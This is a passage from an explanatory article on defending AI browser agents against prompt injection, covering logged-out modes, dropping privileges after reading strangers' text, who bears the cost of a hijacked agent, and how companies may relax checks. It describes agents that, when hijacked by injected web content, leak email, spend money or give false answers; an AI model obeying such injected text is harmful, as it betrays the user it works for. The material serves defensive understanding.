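An agent can also work without the user's logins, which protects their accounts even if the model follows every injection it reads. Atlas has a logged-out mode, and OpenAI recommends it whenever a task doesn't need an account. Willison calls the mode "very smart" and often uses the same approach with programming agents. People could also browse logged out in a separate window, but few would put up with that all day. The inconvenience wouldn't stop an agent from working this way, though it might bother the user.

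Many valuable tasks need an account. A user could have the agent compare hotels while logged out and then log in to book one, but an injection might remain in the notes the agent carries into the second step. An agent without logins could still give a false answer, or spend money if the user has given it a way to pay.

David C quotes a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer: when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. This would prevent a stranger from using a comment to get into the user's email through the agent, but it would also stop the agent from filling the user's shopping cart after reading a recipe with comments. Like the same-origin rule that Trail of Bits proposed, it is safest for agents that mainly read.

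### Who pays for a hijacked agent

In malvertising, an ad network could earn money from a hostile ad while the visitor suffered the harm from the infection. Similarly, when an agent is hijacked, the user or the user's employer loses the money or data. The developer may lose customers, but only if people find out, and it pays for prevention whether or not an attack occurs.

Prevention also makes the product less useful. An agent that asks for confirmation is slower, and one without logins can't manage an inbox. Lawrence thinks AI companies keep giving agents more power because each fears a less cautious rival will win the market. He compares this to the Cold War, when the United States built a thousand long-range missiles because it had greatly overestimated the Soviet arsenal.

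Users have to do some of the security work themselves. OpenAI advises them to limit logins, check confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions. The advice is sensible, but Willison thinks it is unfair to burden almost any user with security decisions. He also found that one safeguard did not seem to work as described when he tried it in October 2025. Atlas was supposed to pause on sensitive sites when the user looked away, but it kept going on GitHub and an online bank's site. He also objects to OpenAI's aim of making its agent as trustworthy as a careful colleague, because an AI system, unlike a colleague, faces no consequences for abusing that trust.

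Publishers would bear part of the cost of removing ads. If a browser never requests the ad, the publisher loses the sale. If the browser loads the ad and hides it only from the model, the advertiser may pay for an ad that nobody looks at. Google has interests on both sides because it makes Chrome and runs one of the largest ad exchanges.

Developers have more reason to pay for safeguards that also improve the product, because a safeguard that saves time is much easier to sell than one that removes the agent's logins. Anthropic's automatic checks for Claude Code use extra computing power, which the company stopped charging most of its subscribers for in August 2026. It also reported that business customers who adopted the checks completed about 25% more code changes, because the agent paused to ask less often. Those customers chose to use the checks, so the checks may not have caused the whole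 increase.

The lack of known disasters weakens the pressure to do more. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the "normalization of deviance", which helps explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An organisation takes a risk, nothing goes wrong, and it gradually comes to treat the risk as safe. Rehberger applies this idea to AI in an essay that Willison discusses. Companies may relax their checks on agents in the same way, especially if successful attacks leave no sign. A user who never learns that an agent leaked an email has no reason to complain or switch to a safer product.
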